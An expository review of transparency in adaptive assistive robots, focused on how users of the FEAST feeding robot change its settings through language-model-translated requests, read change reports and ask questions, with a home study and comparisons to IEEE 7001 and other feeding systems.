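# Transparency in adaptive robots: how users refine a robot's behaviour by asking questions and giving feedback

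## Why a robot that adapts has to show how it is set

An adaptive robot changes its behaviour while people use it, either because a user asks for a change or because the robot learns from the user. Examples include robot tutors that adjust their feedback to a child's pace and robot arms that feed people who cannot lift a fork. A user can learn how a fixed machine behaves once, but an adaptive robot may behave differently from one day to the next. A user who wants the old behaviour back needs a way to find out what changed.

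Transparency is the degree to which a user can find out how the robot is set, what it is doing and what it will do. A setting here is a stored value that governs behaviour, such as the speed of an arm. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) defines a transparent system as one that gives people enough information about its internal state to accomplish their objectives. One objective for users of an adaptive robot is to notice and correct wrong changes. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), a study of a feeding robot, reports that care recipients who might use such a robot wanted any adaptation to be transparent so that they could understand and predict the system.

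### Who changes the behaviour

The word "adaptive" covers several arrangements that differ in who controls the robot's behaviour. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by who starts the change, how it happens and how far it reaches. In customisation, the user configures the robot, for instance by picking its voice. The options are usually fixed, and a setting stays the same until the user changes it. In what the review calls adaptation, the robot reacts to circumstances, for instance by lowering its voice in a noisy room or turning to face a speaker, and it need not keep any record of the individual. Personalisation depends on such a record. The robot builds a model of one person, which might include an older adult's daily routine, and uses it to time reminders, often without any instruction from that person.

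These are regions of a continuum, and real robots combine them. Andriella and colleagues call customisation potentially more transparent, because the user decides on the change and the system infers nothing. It also takes the user time and effort, and it puts people without technical confidence at a disadvantage. The advantage in transparency holds only while the user sets the value directly. If the user speaks a request in ordinary language and a language model converts it into a stored value, the software chooses that value, which involves some inference.

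### The correction loop

Changing a robot's behaviour takes four steps. The user forms a wish, then states it as a change request, an instruction to alter behaviour. The robot changes something, and the user compares the result with the wish. If the two differ, the user tries again with a better request. This process can tolerate a good deal of error in the middle steps, since a clumsy request only means another round, but it fails when the user cannot tell what the robot changed.

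A hypothetical household robot arm has a spoon, a cup holder and a cloth, each with its own speed setting from 1 to 5. All three are set to 4. While the arm is using the spoon, the user says "go slower", meaning with every tool. The software lowers only the spoon's speed, to 2. When the arm then puts down the spoon and fetches the cup, it still moves at speed 4.

To the user it looks as if nothing happened. The software may have misread the scope of the request, or refused it because it fell outside a permitted range. There may also be a fault, such as a microphone that did not pick up the sentence or motors that did not respond to the new value. A misunderstanding calls for rewording, a refusal for a question about the limits, and a fault for a technician. A wrong guess can make matters worse. If the user repeats "slower" the next time the spoon comes out, the spoon slows to a crawl at speed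 1, while the cup still arrives at 4. The user could avoid guessing if a screen showed "spoon 2, cup 4, cloth 4", or if the system gave a change report, a short message stating what it altered.

The same mistake can also look like success. If the arm keeps using the spoon for ten minutes, the user sees it slow down, concludes that the request worked, and finds out otherwise at the next drink.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. It lists five situations that can lie behind a question such as "Why can you not grasp the apple?" The object may be missing from the robot's database. The object may be of a known type, but the cameras have not found it in the scene. The robot may have no training for the action, such as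 cutting. It may have the training but lack a precondition; for example, it cannot pour until its software registers that it is holding a container. Or the robot may be able to perform the action after all. A person watching an arm that does not move has little information to tell these situations apart.

Besch and colleagues' system searches the robot's stored models and reports the mismatch it finds, which the user can then dispute. If the robot will not act because its software lists the microwave as closed, the user can say it is open, and the software overwrites the stored state. Teaching the robot a new object or skill often takes an expert, so the researchers limited recovery to errors about the current scene.

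### Norman's two gulfs

The difficulty is older than adaptive robots. In *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gulfs between a person, who has goals framed in their own terms, and a device, which has controls and physical states. The gulf of execution is the gap between having a goal and operating the controls correctly to reach it. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between the device's state and the person's judgement of whether they have reached the goal.

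Norman divided the crossing into seven stages. The person sets a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it, then perceives the state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. He offered this as an approximation and noted that people skip and repeat stages. The correction loop is a coarser version that adds a stage for the robot. Norman's stages all belong to the person, which is enough for a tap because it responds to the hand in a fixed way. A robot needs its own stage because it has to interpret a sentence and may respond in several ways.

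Norman's best example is his own refrigerator. It had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", and instructions to allow 24 hours after an adjustment. The labels suggested that each control set the temperature of one compartment. Norman suspected that the refrigerator really had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism, and that the other control divided the cold air between the compartments, so that each control affected both temperatures. By the time the temperature settled, the owner might well have forgotten the adjustment. With the three-tool arm, too, the user guesses wrongly at what the request controls and sees the evidence late.

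Spoken requests considerably narrow the gulf of execution, since users can state a wish almost as it occurred to them. They don't narrow the gulf of evaluation and may widen it, because users may not know which setting a request changed, as they would after turning a dial from 4 to 2.

### Mental models

Users who cannot see inside a machine predict its behaviour from a mental model, their own picture of how it works. According to Norman, these models are incomplete and inaccurate, but they guide much of what people do. He also insisted that users never receive the designer's understanding of the machine directly. They build their models from what he called the system image: the controls, displays, manual and error messages.

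A user's picture of a learning robot can also go out of date. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what the robot has learned and what its human teacher thinks it has learned, and notes that repeated observation reveals only parts of the learning. The gap also affects the teaching, since according to *Teaching is a Process* (2026), efficient teaching requires the teacher's mental model to match what the robot is capable of learning. The robot's appearance may add to the problem. People attribute more mental capacities to robots that look more human, and *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) links wrong beliefs about those capacities to poor prediction and communication failures.

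A display can help people understand a robot better, though not fully. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested this with a small tracked robot that roamed a pen in search of people. Six drives with different priorities controlled it, including avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and sleeping to save the battery. One group of viewers saw only the robot, while the other also saw an unexplained live diagram that highlighted the active drive. The viewers then answered questions about what the robot was doing and why, and a marker who did not know their group scored the answers from 0 to 6. Among the 45 people who watched a video, the mean score was 1.86 without the diagram and 3.39 with it. Among the 55 who watched the robot in person at a science centre, it was 1.89 without the diagram and 3.52 with it.

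That is a large gain from a crude intervention, but with a mean score of about 3.5 out of 6, viewers still had many wrong ideas about the robot. Some with technical degrees wrongly thought it was building a three-dimensional map or looking for certain colours. Participants also could not alter the robot, so the experiments measured understanding but did not test whether better understanding leads users to catch and fix a wrong setting.

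### Settings, next actions, reasons and motion

The diagram disclosed one thing, the active drive. A robot can disclose several others, and they are not interchangeable when the aim is correction.

A report of settings lists stored values and is the most direct evidence of what a change request did. A forecast describes what the robot will do next or what it is waiting for the user to do. Walker describes a common case where a forecast is missing, in which an observer sees a robot standing still and cannot tell whether it has finished its task or paused for a moment. A robot whose software plans a whole task in advance can display the plan, while one that reacts from moment to moment may be able to describe only its next action.

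An explanation states why the system did or will do something, but it can be true without being helpful. Suppose the user asks the arm why it moved the spoon slowly, and it answers, "Because you asked me to go slower." The cup and the cloth are still set to 4, yet the user is now more confident that the request worked.

A robot can also inform people through its motion, without a screen or a voice. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* describes legible motion as movement that makes the robot's goal clear to an observer. For example, an arm reaching for the left of two neighbouring cups might swing wide to the left early on, so that nobody thinks it is heading for the other. Predictable motion is the movement that an observer who already knew the goal would expect. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found that the two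 can conflict. Most people would expect the arm to reach directly for the cup, but the first half of that movement may be ambiguous. In later work, Dragan and Srinivasa still listed generating legible motion on the fly in complex situations as a remaining challenge. Even at its best, legible motion reveals the goal of the current movement and cannot convey the speed set for a tool that is lying on the table.

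Designers can supply any of these and still leave the user uninformed. *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (2026) distinguishes intending to be transparent from actually being transparent in an interaction, and only actual transparency helps the user.

### Three levels of awareness

A well-known scheme for deciding what to show comes from military research and builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which describes how well a person grasps a changing environment. Endsley distinguished perception of the basic elements, comprehension of what they mean together, and projection of what will happen next. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) asked what an autonomous system must display to support its operator in each.

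At level 1, the display shows the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. For the household arm, these would be the three speeds and its plan to fetch the cup next. Level 2 adds the reasoning and constraints behind the action. In this case, the software applied the request to the spoon because the spoon was in use when the request came. Level 3 gives predicted consequences, such as the cup arriving at the old speed, with their likelihood and uncertainty.

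The display levels need not build on one another as Endsley's do, so an operator short of time may do well with only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. Each added item gives the operator more to read, and Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as a result unless the design compensates. They did not expect trust to rise in step with transparency, because a good display should lower an operator's trust in an unreliable machine. A high trust rating is therefore poor evidence that a display works, and performance is a better test. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises later simulation experiments in which operators performed their tasks better as the machines became more transparent.

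### Policies and reward functions

The household arm's speeds are easy to report because each is a single number with an obvious name. Robots that learn often store what they have learned in a less readable form.

One such form is a policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action. A programmer can write a policy ("if the user turns away, hold still"), or the robot can learn one from demonstrations. Walker notes that developers can explain a scripted decision by tracing it to a line of program logic, while a learned decision may depend on differences between numbers that mean nothing to the user.

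Another is a reward function, a score over behaviours that stands for what the user prefers and that the robot tries to maximise. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, use a common version in which the score is a weighted sum of features, a feature being a measurable property of the situation:

R = θ·Φ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Here Φ is the list of feature values for a particular movement (they write it as f), and θ is the list of weights, one for each feature. In their running example, an arm puts away dishes. One feature is how high the arm carries a dish, and another is how far the dish is from the stack where it belongs. A user who worries about breakages wants the dishes kept low, which gives height a negative weight, so higher paths score lower. They also fix the overall magnitude of θ at 1, which doesn't affect the ranking of the paths, because doubling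 every weight would leave that ranking unchanged.

An example with invented numbers shows how an error in the weights can go unnoticed. Suppose the user's true weights are −0.6 for height and −0.8 for stacking distance, so a neat stack matters somewhat more than a low path. The robot has learned them the wrong way round. It can take path A or B in the first kitchen, but only C or D in a second, more crowded one. Under the true weights, the sum for path A is (−0.6 × 0.2) + (−0.8 × 0.1) = −0.20.

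| Path | Height | Stacking distance | Score, true weights (−0.6, −0.8) | Score, learned weights (−0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | −0.54 | −0.72 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.34 | −0.29 |

In the first kitchen, the true and learned weights both favour A, and the robot behaves exactly as the user wants. In the second, the true weights favour C, which carries the plate higher and places it exactly on the stack. But the learned weights favour D, so the robot keeps the plate low and sets it down well away from the stack. The user could not have predicted this from what they saw in the first kitchen.

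Printing the weights on a screen would show how the robot is set, but most people would find them useless, because the effect of "height −0.8" depends on the other weight and on which paths are available. Before users can correct a learned reward function, someone has to put it in a form they can check against what they want, such as a pair of movements to compare or a named preference.

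## How the FEAST feeding robot lets users change it and question it

FEAST avoids most of the difficulty with learned weights because it stores users' preferences as named settings with readable values. Jenamani and colleagues built it around a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair or a stand. The arm feeds the user, holds out a cup with a straw and brings a cloth to the mouth for wiping, switching between these tools by itself. Users change its behaviour by typing or speaking a sentence, which a language model translates into new values. They can also ask how the robot is set or why it did something, and get a written answer.

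### What care recipients asked for

The team began by interviewing 21 people who need help with eating. Two of them, called community researchers, had worked with the team since late 2022 and are co-authors. The other 19 were aged 20 to 62, lived across the United States and had conditions such as cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injury. Some had never used a feeding device, while one had relied on a mechanical feeder for more than 20 years.

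Each online session lasted 90 minutes and used short videos to start the discussion. In the first video of one sequence, the robot held food just outside a person's mouth and the person leaned forward to take it. In the second, the same method failed with someone who could barely move their neck. In the third, the robot placed the food inside that person's mouth. The interviewers then asked what the participant would need, given their own abilities. Further videos led to questions about personal habits and where people eat.

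The researchers collected 46 types of request from these conversations, in seven categories. Some are about whole functions, such as help with drinking or keeping the food warm. Others are about signals, such as a beep instead of a voice, or details, such as how close the fork comes to the mouth.

Participants often wanted opposite things. One wanted the arm to move as fast as possible until just before it reached the head, while another has a tracheostomy and must eat slowly. One would let the robot choose the bites during a social meal, but another disliked the idea of pressing a switch and waiting for something to happen, because it would feel like losing control. Participants also expected their own wishes to vary with who they were eating with, their energy during the day and the course of their illness, so configuring the robot once for each person would not be enough.

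Jenamani and colleagues drew three tenets from the interviews: adaptability, transparency and safety. Adaptability means the system changes its behaviour when users ask. On safety, one participant pointed out that the robot should not follow a user's head when the user turns to look at something else.

The interviews are good evidence of how much people's wishes differ, but weaker evidence about transparency, because participants were responding to videos and had not lived with a robot whose behaviour kept changing. They could say that they wanted to understand the robot, but not what information they would look for during a meal.

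### Skills, steps and settings

FEAST divides a meal into skills, such as picking up a tool or a bite of food, and planning software puts them in order. If the user asks for a drink while the robot is holding the fork, the plan is to put the fork away, pick up the mug and bring it to the user.

Within each skill, the robot follows a behaviour tree, which is a branching plan of named steps and conditions. By default, it begins a bite by taking a camera image of the plate and using it to propose the next piece of food. The user has ten seconds to choose another before the robot goes ahead. Once the food is on the fork, the user confirms on a tablet that they are ready. The arm moves in front of the user's face, and a voice says, "Please open your mouth when ready." When the user opens their mouth, the arm makes its final approach. A force sensor in the utensil detects the bite, while for a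 sip or a wipe the user nods to finish. The arm then backs away, and after another ten seconds it repeats the last task unless the user chooses something else.

Users can alter many of these waits and signals. The tree for acquiring a bite, for example, has three settings:

- speed, which can be low, medium or high
- the waiting time before the robot continues by itself, from 5 to 100 seconds
- whether the robot asks for confirmation, true or false

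The researchers gave every step and setting a readable name and a short description so that a language model could match ordinary sentences to them.

The same flexibility makes the robot harder to keep track of. If a user has replaced the nod with a button for drinks, and the open mouth with another gesture for food, they have to remember which signal to give at each point. Voice prompts, text on the tablet and a light near the camera can all help, although users may switch the voice off.

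### From a sentence to a changed setting

The researchers give "always move as fast as possible" as an example of a change request. The software sends this sentence to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, along with a brief description of the situation, the behaviour trees and the format for the reply. The model must return a list of specific updates, which in this case should set the speed to high in every tree that has a speed setting.

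Complaints are harder for the model to translate than instructions. A user who says "The robot is too slow right now" hasn't named a setting or said what should happen. The researchers found that the model did better when it first rephrased such a request as a specific setting to change in the robot's software.

A conventional program then checks whether the model's reply has the right format and whether every step and setting in the list exists. If the model had written "velocity" for a setting called "speed", the check would fail. The software would then return the error to the model and ask for a new list, which it can do up to three times.

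The software then checks that the update is safe. A new value must lie within the permitted range, so "high" passes, but a waiting time of 180 seconds does not. A request can also add a step to a tree, but the step must be a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retraction of the arm. The robot may retract only from a limited set of positions that the researchers have tested. If an update fails the check, the software reports a failure.

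Neither check compares the updates with what the user meant. Suppose a user wants only the cup to move faster, and the model raises the speed of the fork. The setting exists and the value is in range, so the change passes both checks. The retries do not help, because they start only after an error in form. The range check considers one setting at a time, so it protects the user only if the permitted values are safe in every combination. FEAST has other protections that do not depend on the language model, including emergency stop buttons, a fork holder that breaks apart under excessive force and a monitor that halts the robot when a sensor fails.

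The change report gives the user the best chance to notice a misunderstanding before the next bite. The language model receives the original request, the list of updates and the outcome of the checks, and writes a short message for a non-technical reader. Because the model receives the outcomes, the report can show which changes worked and which did not. According to one report from a home meal, for instance, the robot had sped up for drinks and wipes but not for the utensil.

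The input also contains the user's own wording, so a summary that follows that wording too closely could describe the change the user wanted instead of the one the software made. A fixed template such as "fork speed: medium to high" would avoid this, but a request that altered ten trees would produce a long list.

### Custom gestures

Gestures are the only area where users can add something that is not already on a list. This helps people who cannot nod or open their mouths wide, and people who need a signal that the robot will not confuse with talking. The user names and describes a new gesture, then records three to five examples of it and three to five of other movements. GPT-4o writes a short program to tell the two apart, with adjustable thresholds such as how far the head must turn. The software tries different threshold values and keeps those that classify the examples best. If the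 program still gets an example wrong, GPT-4o can try again up to three times.

Few users could check such a program by reading it, so FEAST shows them how it performs. The interface displays the detector's accuracy, and the user can test the detector with the arm in front of their face and no utensil in the gripper. The test is probably more informative than the accuracy figure, because with six to ten examples, a single error changes the accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points.

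The researchers also compared personalised detectors with detectors without personalised thresholds. Three people without disabilities imitated eight gestures while straps limited their movement, and an occupational therapist checked the imitations against recordings from the interviews. The personalised detectors had an average F1 score of 0.90, against 0.63 for the others. F1 combines missed gestures and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1. However, by their description, the researchers scored the detectors on the same examples they had used to build them, so the scores measure how well the detectors fit the recorded movements. The detectors may do worse at a later meal.

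### How the robot answers questions

A question to the robot is a user's query about its behaviour or settings. Users enter questions on the same page as change requests, but questions do not alter anything. The language model receives a general description of how FEAST works, the user's earlier questions with their answers, and four records of the robot's current state:

- the behaviour trees as they now stand, with a description of each step and setting
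- a log of the steps that the robot has completed or is carrying out
- a log of what its sensors have detected, such as the food on the plate, the position of the user's head and any gestures
- a log of safety checks, including any that failed

The model needs different records to answer different questions. It can find the answer to "How fast will you bring the fork?" in the trees, but it may need the safety log to answer "Why did you stop?" For "What are you waiting for?", it has to find the current step in one record and the signal that ends that step in another. None of the four records is a history of earlier settings, so a user who wants yesterday's speed back can find out today's value, but the model may have no reliable source for the old one.

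The model writes each answer as new text based on these records, so it can omit a setting, misread it or mention one that does not exist, even when every record is correct. A display that copied stored values to the screen would be wrong only if its software had a fault. An early mistake may also persist, since earlier answers are part of the input for later ones. Jenamani and colleagues list this among the system's limitations. The features that help users catch the language model's errors also rely on language models, and the researchers call for work on fallback mechanisms.

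*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), a checklist for assessing systems that explain themselves, includes questions about how a system derives its explanations and how anyone can know that they match the actual reasons. FEAST does well on the first question. The behaviour trees control the skills, so an answer based on them starts from the real causes of what the robot does. The second question is harder for users, because the interface that Jenamani and colleagues describe has no page for looking up the stored values, though a researcher could compare an answer with the trees line by line.

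Unlike a display, a system that composes answers lets users ask questions in their own words, without knowing what a setting is called, and ask about situations that have not yet occurred.

### What IEEE 7001 requires

The researchers assess FEAST's transparency against IEEE 7001-2021, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, a technical standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional organisation. The standard sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for five groups with different needs: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), a study of how designers view the standard, reproduces the levels for users. The table paraphrases them and adds what FEAST provides.

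| Level | Requirement for users | What FEAST provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessible information on scenarios and general principles of operation | An instruction manual |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Demonstration videos, and tests of custom gestures on the robot |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the latest activity | Answers to users' questions |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of activity in a given situation | Answers to "what if" questions |
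| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Regular summaries of what has changed |

Jenamani and colleagues, assessing their own system, write that FEAST "aims to meet all these levels". This is easy to accept for Level 1 but doubtful for Level 2, because a video is not interactive and the gesture tests cover only a small part of the system.

FEAST clearly has the functions required for levels 3 and 4. However, its "what if" answers are predictions that the language model infers from the trees and descriptions. The software does not check them by running the tree through the imagined situation.

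For level 5, the software compares the robot's state with its earlier state at fixed intervals. If something has changed, the language model writes an explanation, which the tablet shows only when no other page is open, so users don't see explanations while they are doing something else on it. As the researchers describe it, the model's input consists of the two states and an account of how the system works, with no separate information about what this user needs to know. There is therefore little evidence of the adaptation that level 5 calls for.

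A high level also guarantees less than it might seem to. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft of the standard, which they were helping to write. A robot could meet a higher level for users without meeting the lower ones. A system complied if it reached level 1 for a single group, and a user manual was enough for that. A system met a level if it demonstrably had the required feature. The draft defined transparency as an honest transfer of information, which rules out false statements, but checking that a robot has a "why did you just do that?" function does not measure how often its answers are right.

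The drafters disagreed over whether a plain log was enough or whether the system should put the information in context for the reader. Adding context requires the system to interpret events, which Winfield and colleagues note could introduce bias or errors. FEAST's composed answers raise the same problem.

The standard does not require robots to let users change anything. It defines transparency in terms of transferring information, and its levels for users consist of manuals, training and explanations. A robot with no adjustable settings could reach level 5 by explaining itself continuously. FEAST's users can act on an explanation because the researchers separately committed to adaptability. A user who wants to correct the robot needs both transparency and adaptability.

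IEEE has not revised the standard since publishing it in March 2022. IEEE (2022) lists it as active and shows no current project for the working group that wrote it, and GlobalSpec's standards catalogue lists the 2021 text as the latest.

Schor and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build automated systems and showed each of them one of the first three levels, applied to either a video site's content moderation or a lender's credit scoring. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven rejected it. One asked how detailed an explanation of recent activity should be. FEAST's designers faced the same question for a robot, and they left the amount of detail largely to a language model instructed to be concise.

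### Coverage of the 46 request types

Jenamani and colleagues also judged how many of the 46 request types FEAST and two other research systems can meet. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that users adjust through a settings menu. *FLAIR* (Jenamani, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that plans sequences of movements for picking up realistic meals. FLAIR lets users say in ordinary language what order they want to eat their food in, and FEAST builds on it for that task.

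| System | What users can change, and how | Request types met, of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| FEAST | Many settings, through free language; new gestures, through examples | 36 |
| Nanavati and colleagues | Selected settings, through a menu | 17 |
| FLAIR | Mainly the order of bites, through free language | 15 |

Much of the gap between FEAST and the other two systems has causes other than free language. FEAST also gets credit for helping with drinking and wiping, for having a button and a light, and for tools that block less of the user's view. The other two systems were designed only to feed. The researchers explicitly attribute FEAST's success to a change request in only six of the 46 rows: bite size, the angle of the fork, distance from the mouth, speed, retraction and custom voice prompts. Custom gestures, which combine a description with recorded examples, make a seventh.

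The comparison also favours FEAST because the team that scored all three systems had collected the 46 types and used them to develop the robot. At least one row appears to be wrong, since it lists Nanavati and colleagues' robot as unable to detect the end of a transfer, next to a note that all the systems can. Correcting it would raise that robot's total to 18, which would barely change the comparison.

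In two rows of the table, Nanavati and colleagues' robot gives users more control than FEAST does. Only Nanavati and colleagues' robot lets users adjust the fixed positions that the arm passes through, or switch between saved arrangements for different scenes. FEAST users need an experimenter to do either.

### A settings menu or free language

Nanavati and colleagues' menu lets users set the arm's positions above the plate, at rest and in front of the face. Users can also change the arm's speed near the mouth, how far away it stops and whether it waits for their approval between stages. They can try out the new movement immediately after a change.

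One of FEAST's community researchers, a 43-year-old man with quadriplegia, used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. He repeatedly changed the arm's resting position and tested the movements to and from it until the arm stayed well clear of his computer. He adjusted the arm's position in front of his face the same way, checking each time whether the camera could still detect him reliably. The researchers concluded that users need "transparency into the downstream impacts of parameters".

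This goes further than a report of settings, such as a list of joint angles, which would have shown him exactly how the arm was set but not whether it would hit the laptop. FEAST offers a similar trial for gestures. For most other changes, the user reads the change report and sees the effect at the next bite or sip.

With a menu, the software also doesn't have to interpret a sentence, so the robot cannot mistake a request about the cup for one about the fork. But users have to find the right control, and they will not want to manage everything. The man replied "Totally automate that" when the researchers showed him how the software represented obstacles around him and discussed ways he could customise it.

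Making requests in their own words suits people who find menus slow, including one FEAST user who moves a pointer with a reflective dot on his nose. One sentence can change the speed of every tool. But Nanavati and colleagues observed that people who relied on voice control could not operate the robot while talking or chewing.

Users can phrase a request however they like, but apart from custom gestures, the result must be a new value for an existing setting or one of the three permitted steps. For example, FEAST has only one setting for how deep it dips food in sauce, so it can't store a preference for plenty of sauce on the potatoes and little on the chicken. The user would have to change the depth between bites.

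FEAST could combine the two approaches by listing the current value of each setting beside the box for requests. Users could then speak a change and check it without relying on a second piece of generated text. The list would need grouping, since several trees have their own speed setting.

### Later work

The 2026 study *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* describes FEAST as emphasising transparency. It also identifies an open challenge: building a single system that supports both social dining and individual customisation across diverse users and situations.

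Jenamani, Dodson and Bhattacharjee, who co-wrote the FEAST paper, have since contributed to WAFFLE, a system that helps feeding robots adapt to the natural flow of eating. Carnegie Mellon University, which developed WAFFLE with Cornell, reported that it won a best paper award at the 2026 Conference on Human-Robot Interaction. A robot that follows the flow of a meal has to adjust without waiting for a change request. FEAST's change reports would not cover these adjustments, because they summarise the response to a request.

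## What users asked and changed during six meals at home

Jenamani and colleagues tested FEAST in January 2025 in the homes of the two community researchers who had helped develop it. Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, leans forward to take a bite and operates the tablet with one arm. Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury and can barely move his head, so the robot places food inside his mouth. He moves the pointer with a dot on his nose.

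Both users began with a training meal, in which the researchers explained the system and showed how to change it. Over the next four days, each ate three more meals, one with no distraction, one in front of the television and one with a researcher for company. The researchers set up the scene each time, for instance by entering the height of the table, and carried the settings from each user's first meal over to the later ones. They were also available to fix faults and answer questions.

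The paper's appendix lists the requests, answers and interventions. The counts below exclude two other meals with Howe that ended early, one because time ran out and one because the arm fell, possibly after a voltage drop.

| Meal | Change requests | Questions to the robot | Questions to experimenters | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Whitneck, no distraction | 10 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 2: Whitneck, television | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
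| 3: Howe, no distraction | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 4: Howe, company | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5: Howe, television | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 6: Whitneck, company | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 29 | 3 | 20 | 18 |

Of the 18 interventions, eight were for the web interface, nearly always because a network fault blocked a command, and seven were for hardware, including four for a damaged marker on the mug's handle, so most had little to do with settings. The robot picked up food in about 89% of attempts and delivered it in about 93%, and both users either cleared their plates or ate until they were full.

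After each meal, the users filled in the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding, effortful and frustrating a task was. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is easier. Whitneck averaged 22 and Howe 7. The researchers compare these scores with a reference value of 37, which comes from a meta-analysis of the questionnaire's use and is not specific to feeding. Nanavati and colleagues used the same reference value for their own robot. The six people who ate a meal with it on campus scored between 17.5 and 38.3, and only one exceeded 37, so users can report a low workload without free-language requests or a question page.

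In the final survey, Whitneck and Howe rated FEAST highly for adaptability and safety but noted that its transparency could be improved. Only one survey statement covered transparency, "I find this meal-assistance system to be transparent", so there are no separate ratings for the change reports and the answers to questions.

### Getting a button to end the sips

By default, the user nods to end a sip. When Whitneck leaned forward to drink, their head also dipped, the software detected this as a nod, and the robot moved the cup away too soon. During the first meal, an experimenter pointed out that using a button would avoid the problem. Whitneck sent the request "Use button when completing a transfer when taking a sip". In FEAST, a transfer means bringing a tool to the mouth and waiting for the user to finish.

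According to the change report, the button would now complete transfers of drinks, utensils and wipes. The language model had applied a request about one tool to all three. Whitneck would also have to press the button after every mouthful, even though a force sensor normally detects the end of a bite.

Whitneck then asked what the default action was for completing a transfer, and the answer was a button press. Whitneck also asked what other ways there were, and the answer was a "sense" interaction, in which the robot detects the end by itself, or a timeout. The answers confirmed that the button was in force and introduced the word "sense" for the alternative. They did not include which tools the button applied to, though the change report had already listed them.

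Four more requests followed. The table shows the signal for each tool according to the change reports.

| Whitneck's request | Bites | Sips | Wipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button for sips | button | button | button |
| Sensing for bites | sensing | sensing | sensing |
| Button only for sips | button | button | button |
| Sensing for bites, but not for sips or wipes | sensing | "automatically" | "automatically" |
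| Sensing for bites, button for sips, button for wipes | sensing | button | button |

The request for sensing took its key word from the robot's answer and mentioned only bites, but the model again changed all three tools. This presumably brought back the original problem, the nod for sips. Adding "only" to the next request made no difference. Whitneck then covered all three tools in one sentence, which ruled out sensors for sips and wipes but didn't name a replacement. According to the report, these transfers would now complete automatically, so the model may have chosen the timeout. The last request gave each tool its own signal, and the report matched it.

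Whenever Whitneck left a detail unspecified, the model filled it in, usually by copying one signal to every tool. The wording that worked specified every detail, but neither answer included advice to do this. Whitneck could have inferred it from the change reports or learned it from an experimenter, who explained at some point in the meal how to word requests about buttons and sensors.

The final arrangement used the button for both sips and wipes, which Whitneck may have wanted from the start or decided on along the way. The first request mentioned only a sip, but Jenamani and colleagues describe it as an attempt to change the signal for wipes. The nod had also been unreliable for wiping.

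### Mistakes that showed up in change reports

Earlier in the same meal, a question had helped more directly. Whitneck had asked the robot to feed as fast as it could and learned from the change report that the utensil had not sped up. The robot's answer to "How can I speed up Feeding me with a utensil" listed four actions with a speed setting (picking up the utensil, acquiring a bite, bringing it to the mouth and putting the utensil away) and gave the value to choose, "high". Whitneck used those terms in the next request, and the software accepted it. But the new report mentioned only acquiring a bite, so Whitneck could not tell from it whether the fork would also move to the mouth faster.

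The users asked the robot only those three questions in six meals. For other information, they relied on the change reports, the robot's behaviour and the experimenters. According to eight of the 29 change reports, some or all of the change had failed. In the second meal, for instance, Whitneck learned that the robot would now continue by itself after five seconds for bites and drinks, but not for wipes.

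Other reports revealed a misunderstanding because they described a change the user didn't want. Howe wanted to remove the pages that asked him to press "continue". One of his requests reached the robot as "Top show continue confirmation pages on the web interface", probably because the S of "stop" got lost. The robot reported that it would now ask for confirmation, the opposite of what he wanted. He then sent "Don't show continue pages on the web interface", and the next report described the change he wanted. He didn't question the robot in between, although an experimenter talked to him about the continue pages during the meal.

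A change report is less useful when the user has misjudged the cause. Howe saw the robot dipping his apple slices in ketchup and asked it to stop. He had been selecting ketchup by mistake on the tablet, which no change of settings could fix, and an experimenter had to explain this to him. A question such as "Why are you dipping the apple?" might have helped, because the robot logs the steps it carries out, but Howe did not ask one.

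### Ten scenarios with an occupational therapist

The researchers also tested FEAST with an occupational therapist who had not helped develop it. After reading the manual and having a training meal, the therapist wrote ten scenarios about imagined users, such as someone who cannot open their mouth wide. For each scenario, the therapist adjusted the default settings to suit that person.

This took 13 change requests and 2 questions to the robot, with 2 interventions and 1 explanation from the experimenters. On scales from 1 to 5, the therapist rated success 5 and ease 4.6 on average, and preferred the changed robot to the default one in every scenario. One request was enough in eight scenarios. In the other two, a request failed and the therapist then asked the robot a question.

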